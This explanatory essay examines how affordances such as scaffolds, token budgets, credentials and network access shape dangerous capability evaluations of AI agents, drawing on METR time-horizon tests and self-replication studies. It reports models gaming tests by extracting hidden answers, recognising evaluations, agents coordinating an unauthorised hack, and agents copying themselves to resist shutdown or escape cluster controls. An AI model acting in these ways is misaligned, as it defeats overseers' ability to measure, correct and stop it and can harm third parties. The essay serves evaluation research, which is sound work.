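# Affordances in dangerous capability evaluations and in real AI agent deployments

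## What are affordances, and why does a capability test depend on them?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, issues a command, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. AI companies and outside evaluators use dangerous capability evaluations to test whether these agents can do something that could cause severe harm. One kind, an autonomy evaluation, measures how long or hard a task an agent can complete without human help. Another, a replication evaluation, measures whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself or of another model, or carry out the steps this requires. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

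The same model can attempt different things depending on where it runs. An evaluator might run it in a container, a walled-off part of a computer, with a command line (a shell), a folder of files and a programming task. The container has no internet connection, and the run stops once the model has read and written a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. A developer might run the same model on a laptop to fix a bug. This agent also has a shell, but the laptop is online and holds the developer's saved passwords and access keys. If the task required renting a server, only the agent on the laptop could try, even though both agents use identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

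### Affordances and the other basic terms

The usual word for what separates the two settings is "affordance". The psychologist James Gibson coined it for what an environment offers an animal able to use it. A firm surface at knee height, for example, offers a person a seat. Kozlowska (2021), summarising Jenny Davis's book on the idea, remarks that the word has since gained many meanings. Writers on AI risk often follow *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in November 2023. It defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment makes available to it. Usage still varies. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts the components and design of an agent's system as affordances, and keeps "capabilities"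 for actions such as running code.

A broad definition of affordance works best for comparing tests with deployments. An affordance is anything in an agent's situation that lets it act, such as a tool, a permission, a credential, network access, money, compute or time. Starting affordances are those the agent has when its run begins. Acquired affordances are those it obtains during the run, such as a password it finds in a configuration file, whether or not anyone meant it to have them.

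Evaluators set most of the starting affordances. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and runs its loop of actions. The token budget is the total amount of text the model may read and write in a run, so it limits how long the agent can work. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, such as the closed container above, meant to limit what an agent can reach. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training.

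A test score therefore measures a model together with its affordances. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it on the main tasks, up to a token and time limit, and afterwards check whether the token budget was large enough. A different scaffold or a smaller budget could have produced a different score for the same model.

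Affordances can make a very large difference to a test result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo performed on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the first published results, the model exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The model is old and the skill is narrow, so the size of the jump is weak evidence about today's agents, but the jump does show that the 5% score depended on the test setup as well as the model.

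### What an agent can do now, and what it could come to do

Sharkey and colleagues sort capabilities by which affordances the system is assumed to have. A system's *contextual* capabilities are everything it could do with the affordances it has right now. Browsing the web is not a contextual capability of a model without an internet connection, even if the model is able to browse. *Reachable* capabilities also include what the system could do with affordances it could eventually make available to itself. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator page and do the sum there. *Absolute* capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, including ones it has no means of getting. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, even though it cannot do so until somebody loads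 the model.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the example of a baseball player. "Jian can hit a home run" is a claim about a general ability, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is a claim about one occasion, and the first can be true when the second is false. Statements about what an AI model can do are usually claims about general ability, but the evidence for them comes from particular occasions.

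The evaluator with the closed container observes part of the agent's contextual capabilities in that container. Whoever decides about the laptop needs to know the agent's contextual capabilities there and also its reachable ones, because an agent with a shell, credentials and a connection can gain more capabilities in many ways. Extra affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable capabilities without changing the absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to widen an AI system's affordances. They consider the change in affordances a more direct cause of risk than the formal step from training to deployment.

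A system that starts with few affordances may still have a wide range of reachable capabilities, because it may be able to gain more affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only outside contact is exchanging text with researchers through a terminal, and which might persuade them to connect it to the internet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which adopts their definition of affordances, likewise advises planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. Both warnings concern systems more capable than those of their time, and neither work gives an example of this happening.

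The boundary between a system and its affordances is less clear than the three definitions suggest. Sharkey and colleagues treat a scaffold as part of both. The program that passes text between models changes the affordances, while the prompts inside it change what the system is able to do, because a model can learn from text in its context. For example, a prompt containing documentation for hacking software may teach a model skills it previously lacked. An evaluator who swaps one scaffold for another usually changes both the affordances and the system's abilities, and cannot separate the two effects from the score alone.

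### Capability and inclination

An agent may be able to do something harmful without being inclined to do it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test its propensity, or inclination, to do it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually declined to write harmful text but wrote it for users who found a way around its training. Capability is easier to establish, since one demonstration in any setting is enough. To establish an inclination, evaluators have to sample from the many settings the system might encounter.

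Test results nonetheless mix the two. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A failed run therefore shows a missing capability only if the agent tried. It may instead have refused the task or deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) classifies 32 failed runs by OpenAI's model o1 and attributes 16 to the agent abandoning the task too early. It is hard to tell whether an agent that gives up was unable to continue, and a different prompt or scaffold might have kept it working.

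### What autonomy and replication tests are for

Some of the outcomes that most worry safety researchers would require an agent to carry out a long series of actions without help. Kwa and colleagues name the autonomous development of weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication and adaptation outside human control. Shevlane and colleagues describe what the second might involve under the heading of self-proliferation. A model would break out of its local environment, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or winning over an engineer. It could earn money from online piecework or ransomware, spend it on cloud computing and operate many other AI systems there. It might also find ways to copy out its own code and weights. A replication evaluation tests for parts of this process, while an autonomy evaluation tests for the general ability to keep a long task going, which every part requires.

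Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are bad. A company with such a model would need very strong controls and very strong evidence that the model will behave. If the model lacks those capabilities, much weaker controls and evidence are enough. A negative test result is therefore valuable to a developer, who can argue that the agent failed the test, so it cannot do X, so deployment is acceptable as far as X is concerned.

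Barnett and Thiergart criticise this reasoning, which they say underlies many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Its premise is that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations "likely cannot cause harm using that capability". They argue that tests give only a lower bound on capability. A success proves that the agent can do the task, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model. Sharkey and colleagues also hold that behavioural tests cannot conclusively show that a capability is absent.

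This is correct about proof, but people rarely wait for proof before making safety decisions, and a failure under generous conditions is decent evidence of inability. The weak point is how the result is generalized. The evaluator saw the agent fail at X with certain tools, a certain budget and a certain degree of network access. Concluding that "it cannot do X" leaves out those conditions, and concluding that "deployment is acceptable" applies the result under different ones. To justify the inference, the evaluator has to compare the affordances of the test with those of the deployment, including any that the agent could later acquire.

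### The 50% time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced at METR. It is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% chance of success, as estimated with a statistical model.

To calculate it, METR first times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks. The shortest in the original collection took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Among the longest was an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

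$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human the time *t*. Fitting the formula to the agent's successes and failures gives the time horizon, *h*, and *β*, which governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so *p* is one half.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at each of three task lengths, with the results in the middle column below. With logarithms to base 2, the best fit is a horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of about 0.6. Now suppose the same model gets the results in the right column with a better scaffold.

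| Human time for the task | Successes with the first scaffold | Successes with the second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77 | 92 |
| 2 hours | 50 | 77 |
| 8 hours | 23 | 50 |

The horizon is now 8 hours. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones. The curve plots success against the logarithm of task length, so a gain of 15 to 27 successes per hundred attempts quadruples the horizon. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon just as quickly. With the first scaffold, the agent reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

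The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in units of human working time, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run unattended. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR. An agent can also run for days on easy work without having a long horizon, since METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The even chance of success at the horizon length does not apply to every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

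Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, in which an agent operates a screen as a person would, than for software tasks. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so an affordance that multiplies the horizon by ten may have added a little ability or a lot, depending on where the horizon started. Horizons also depend on how the data are fitted. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models'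 horizons by up to 20%.

By May 2026, the tasks had become too easy for the best agents, and METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

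The human times used in the measurement also depend on affordances. METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and affordances as the agents, and they start each task without the background that someone on the job would have. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors, who lacked that background, took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon therefore compares an agent with a capable newcomer working under much the same test conditions.

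## What do tests of autonomy allow an agent?

METR's published account of how it runs the time-horizon test covers most of the agent's starting affordances, but it has gaps that matter when comparing the test with a deployment.

### How METR runs the time-horizon test

The tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks; RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems; and a set of much shorter problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR designs them to be self-contained, so an agent doesn't need earlier conversations with colleagues or familiarity with an existing project. A program scores the results, so the test can include only tasks whose success a program can check. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and dropping 15, and it also revised 53. It generally changed or dropped tasks because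 the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or agents could easily get a high score without doing the work.

The agent's tools come with the scaffold, which METR chooses after trying the model on its practice tasks. The options include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, as well as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to developers. METR found no significant difference when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. A test agent can run in the same software as a deployed one, but it lacks the developer's machine, files and accounts.

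METR runs each main task six times independently, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Each run starts afresh, so an agent cannot use what it learned in another. The time horizon is based on the success rate across these runs, so it describes performance on a single try. A user who ran a deployed agent six times and kept the best result would do better, provided they could tell which result was best.

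After the runs, METR looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the test infrastructure breaks and some tasks need fixing.

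METR's account does not give the token and time limits or list which tasks allow internet access. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an agent failed an eight-hour task because the task was too hard for it or because it ran out of tokens, and has to rely on METR's own check that the budget was sufficient. The outsider also cannot tell whether the agent could look up documentation or download missing software, as an agent on an ordinary laptop could.

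Other conditions of the test make the agent's work easier. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of ways their tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. That goes too far, since a failure under such easy conditions is informative, though a success is harder to generalize to real work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' results fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

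### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and its suite has few of these for the best agents of 2026. The January enlargement raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed and timed only five of them, and METR uses estimates for the rest. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

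Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon a lot. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. If a sample leaves out the tasks that an agent failed, nothing in the data limits the curve, and the estimated horizon becomes much longer. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR commented, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. Claude Mythos Preview followed three months later with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned about figures above that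 level.

The human times add further uncertainty. METR treats the time for each task as exactly known, although it is sometimes an estimate or based on only a few attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation, the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single horizon. The same should be true of comparisons of one model under two sets of affordances, because an error in the human times affects both results.

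METR's newer suite, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, also moves away from purely automatic scoring. Newsroom America describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and judged none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent cannot pass this kind of test by satisfying a scoring program, but human judgment is slower and harder to repeat across a thousand runs.

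In July, METR tried a test that gives the agent money. Six models worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. METR then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that a 1% gain by humans costs about $2,500, though this figure is very uncertain. The agents started from an entry that people had already improved 78 times, so easy gains were scarce.

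### GPT-5.6 Sol and the forbidden shortcuts

In June 2026, METR ran the 228-task suite on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts) and a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers.

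METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

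The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The model and its runs are the same in all three rows, but the scoring rule can change the result a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves three legitimately, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those four runs are excluded. On a curve as steep as the one in the earlier worked example, these rates correspond to horizons of about 3, 21 and 8 hours.

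If the evaluator had blocked the shortcuts, the agent might have solved anywhere from none to all of those four tasks, so its success rate by permitted means lies between 30% and 70%. Similarly, 11.3 hours and 270 hours are rough lower and upper bounds on what Sol could have done by permitted means, before allowing for chance. That range is too wide to be of much use, and METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement.

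METR's standard method assumes that an agent would have failed every task on which it cheated. This is reasonable if a model cheats only when it is stuck. But a model may also cheat because a shortcut is quicker, and then the method marks it down on tasks it could have solved. Models are unlikely to be cheating because they misunderstand the instructions. METR found that earlier models that exploited its scoring code showed awareness that users would not want this, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. That finding does not show whether the models could have done the tasks without cheating.

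Discarding the runs assumes that the tasks on which the agent cheated were no harder for it than the others. If the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding these runs removes failures and inflates the horizon. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

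Counting the runs as successes assumes that the shortcut would also achieve the goal outside the test, which depends on the shortcut. For example, agents might be told to recover a lost file from a damaged disk, working only from the disk. One agent might tamper with the scoring program so that it reports a success, while another might find a backup copy that the task's designer forgot to delete. Both would have cheated under METR's definition, but only the second would have the file, which would probably please a user who had lost it.

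Sol's two shortcuts fall between these cases. Each depended on something that exists because the task is a test, such as hidden checks or a prewritten answer. A company that needs a new program has no finished copy to find, so the shortcuts are poor evidence that Sol could do weeks of programming. They do show that Sol could find and extract material the designers meant to keep from it. An agent could use the same skill to obtain a password or reach a restricted system, and so gain affordances nobody meant it to have.

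Agents have also used forbidden methods against real targets. In August, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI. Over several days, OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

How to count a forbidden route therefore depends on the evaluator's question. A trick that works only on the scorer should not count as a success when the evaluator is estimating how much programming an agent can do. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. But if the evaluator wants to know what an agent might do if it ignored its instructions, a rule against a shortcut offers little protection, and scoring every shortcut as a failure discards relevant evidence. Because a single time horizon cannot serve both purposes,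 an evaluator could report the score achieved by permitted means and separately list the restrictions the agent got around, noting which ones have counterparts in a deployment.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. A future model that misbehaved much less might only have learned to avoid detection. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment during the tests.

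OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any conclusion, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What the developers report

Developers report their own evaluations mainly in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and risks. Some of the results are judgements about whether a model meets a threshold. In its November card, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested,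 which makes its behaviour in tests a weaker guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic has published estimates of how much faster its models are improving than before. The estimate was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

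To apply a verdict or a speed-up to another setting, a reader also needs to know the agent's tools, scaffold, run length and network settings. A model could meet a threshold in a closed container with a small token budget, or only with open internet access and a week of running time. The second result would be much weaker evidence about a deployment with tight limits.

The speed-up figures also measure something broader than autonomy. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous work. A company could speed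 up greatly this way even if its agents rarely finished a long task alone. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, comes closer to an autonomy evaluation. It estimates how often coding agents finish real research tasks at the company on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one.

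These agents have affordances that a self-contained test lacks. An agent can launch a training run only if it can reach the company's computers and has permission to use them. A low success rate may therefore result from a missing permission, a broken tool, or a lack of ability, and the percentages alone don't show which.

Tests and real deployments also differ in how much agents can spend. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. METR's speedrun test capped each run at $10,000. These amounts are not directly comparable, because a researcher may divide a day's spending among many agents and METR's cap also covered the cost of experiments. Still, they show that a budget that looks generous in a test can be modest by an AI company's standards.

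The agents inside these companies nonetheless do much worse than the time-horizon test suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's data with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's calculation, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's test are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, even though the OpenAI figure was already adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

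Naam takes this as proof that the benchmark misrepresents real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four. Messier tasks and stricter standards of success could explain the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The comparison at least shows that access to a company's own systems does not guarantee an agent a higher score than it would get on a closed test, because the work itself is harder.

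Evaluators sometimes explicitly include assumptions about affordances in their safety arguments. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. It based that judgment partly on the assumption that there were no "risk-critical changes to affordances" compared with the earlier model. If OpenAI later gave the same model much wider access, the horizon would not change, but METR would need to reassess its argument.

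## What do tests of self-replication provide, and what do they leave out?

An autonomy test gives the agent what it needs to begin a task. Replication is harder to test this way because much of the difficulty is in obtaining resources such as model files, a computer and money. If the evaluator supplies one of these, the agent no longer has to obtain it.

### The stages of replication

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, deploying them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those computers. Dividing replication into five stages makes the published studies easier to compare. First, the agent needs access to a model's weights. Second, it needs compute, usually a machine with GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Third, it has to set up a working installation on that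 machine, in which the model answers requests and a scaffold lets it act. Fourth, it needs money or some other way to keep its machines. Fifth, the copies have to survive people's attempts to shut them down.

If an agent must complete every stage in one run, its chance of success is a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

Each *p* is the chance of passing one stage after passing those before it. An agent that passes each stage 80% of the time gets through all five in 33% of runs. When an evaluator gives the agent the result of a stage or leaves the stage out, the score is calculated as if that *p* were 1.

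Testing the stages separately avoids this problem, but success on separate stages doesn't show that a model can complete them all in sequence. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the institute's four capabilities. They judged that none of the five models they tested posed a credible threat of replicating, although the models succeeded at many components. According to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. A model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would meet that threshold, but it would almost always fail a run that required several such steps.

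### The 2023 report: generous help, and still failure

METR made the first detailed public attempt to test for self-replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. METR deliberately left out stealing the weights so that the threshold would still be useful if somebody had already leaked them.

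The team built four agents, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. All four found a password in a file system. Some also made a phone call through an online service, looked up a fact on Wikipedia or listed the day's most-read news stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included those closest to replication: setting up a freely available model on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making sure an agent restarts after a crash. In the restart task, one agent issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if that scaffold had actually been running on the machine.

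The agents failed despite a lot of help. Depending on the task, they received a cloud computing account, a phone-service account, or an email account and a debit card. Agents often could not open accounts with web services themselves, so supplying the accounts let the team test the later steps. Human overseers rewrote the agents' refusals so the runs could continue and corrected faults in the browsing tool. They also intercepted phishing emails and played the part of the victim.

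Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they considered easier than real replication, so failure on them was good evidence that the four agents were far from being able to replicate. They warned that the results could not rule out this capability in near-future agents, which might have better scaffolds, further training or larger underlying models. The tests gave little assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, 100 times the effective compute.

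### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Less than two years later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 systems they tested replicated at least once in ten trials. The researchers told each system to replicate but not how. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy of both the model and its scaffold was running on a second device and answering requests. The largest models had two hours to replicate. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

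All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Pan and colleagues mainly left out models that a company runs on its own servers, because a copied agent would still depend on those servers. The agent therefore had access to the weights from the start. It also had access to compute, since the working definition of replication specifies a target device that the system "has access to", in practice another container on the same physical server. The agent still had to log in, discover which software was missing and get the copy running, so the study does test installation, but it did not require the agent to find or pay for a machine.

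Pan and colleagues at Fudan contrast their result with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had judged that stronger models posed minimal replication risk. The findings are compatible, because the companies scored separate sub-tasks while the Fudan team scored one complete process with two stages already supplied. The Fudan team also used a different scaffold, which made the model list what it did not know and plan three steps ahead before each action. This may partly explain the success. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a response to an earlier paper from the same group, accepts that the models had plausibly crossed a line and argues that researchers should now ask which kinds of replication are possible and how much the scaffold contributes.

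The Fudan team also tried harder scenarios. In one, the target device lacked software, disk space or full network access. In another, the researchers told the system to avoid being shut down. In a third, a system working on an unrelated task detected that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. The team observed successes in all three, which shows that these outcomes were possible but not how often to expect them.

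### Copying inside a company's systems

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the researchers placed agents built on 21 models in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts, stops and counts copies of a service. Companies commonly run online services on such clusters.

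In the first setting, the agent had to bring its own workload back to a healthy level. The usual fix is to add copies, so the test measured whether agents made more than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, both completed all ten trials. Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it in every trial.

In the second setting, an automated process repeatedly removed copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in 90% of trials. In 40%, it "escaped" by setting up a separate deployment that the process did not control.

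The results from Zhang and colleagues show that agents with broad permissions may go well beyond what a job requires when nobody has set a limit. They do not fully support the paper's conclusion that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. The instructions never mention copying, but an agent could hardly complete the second assignment without it, and the researchers defined escape as completing the task.

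In a follow-up experiment, the researchers forbade agents to consume the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in two trials out of ten, compared with nine without the ban. When the researchers also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it replicated in three. The increase is only one trial, but Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of self-preservation. Their results list Claude Sonnet 4 as replicating in all ten trials under the ban, although they write that the Claude models stopped replicating entirely.

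This study tested capability, and it gave the agent nearly everything it needed to replicate. The cluster provided the machines and started the copies. Proprietary models such as Claude ran on their developers' servers, so a new "copy" was another instance of the agent's software calling the same model. The agent did not copy these models' weights, although the paper's definition of self-replication includes copying them. The developer could have stopped all of these instances at once by cutting off access to the model.

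### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told an agent to first break into a target computer, then transfer a model and its scaffold to it and start the copy. Nobody helped the agent during a run.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
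| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The headline figures of 81% and 33% exclude refusals, which is appropriate for measuring capability. They are imprecise because each is based on only 36 runs. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is about 65% to 90%.

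The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easy security flaw and none of the firewalls or monitoring that protect real systems. Each also stored login details for the whole machine in a place where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, which already had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Air and colleagues list all of these limitations and expect that the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into, which they did not test.

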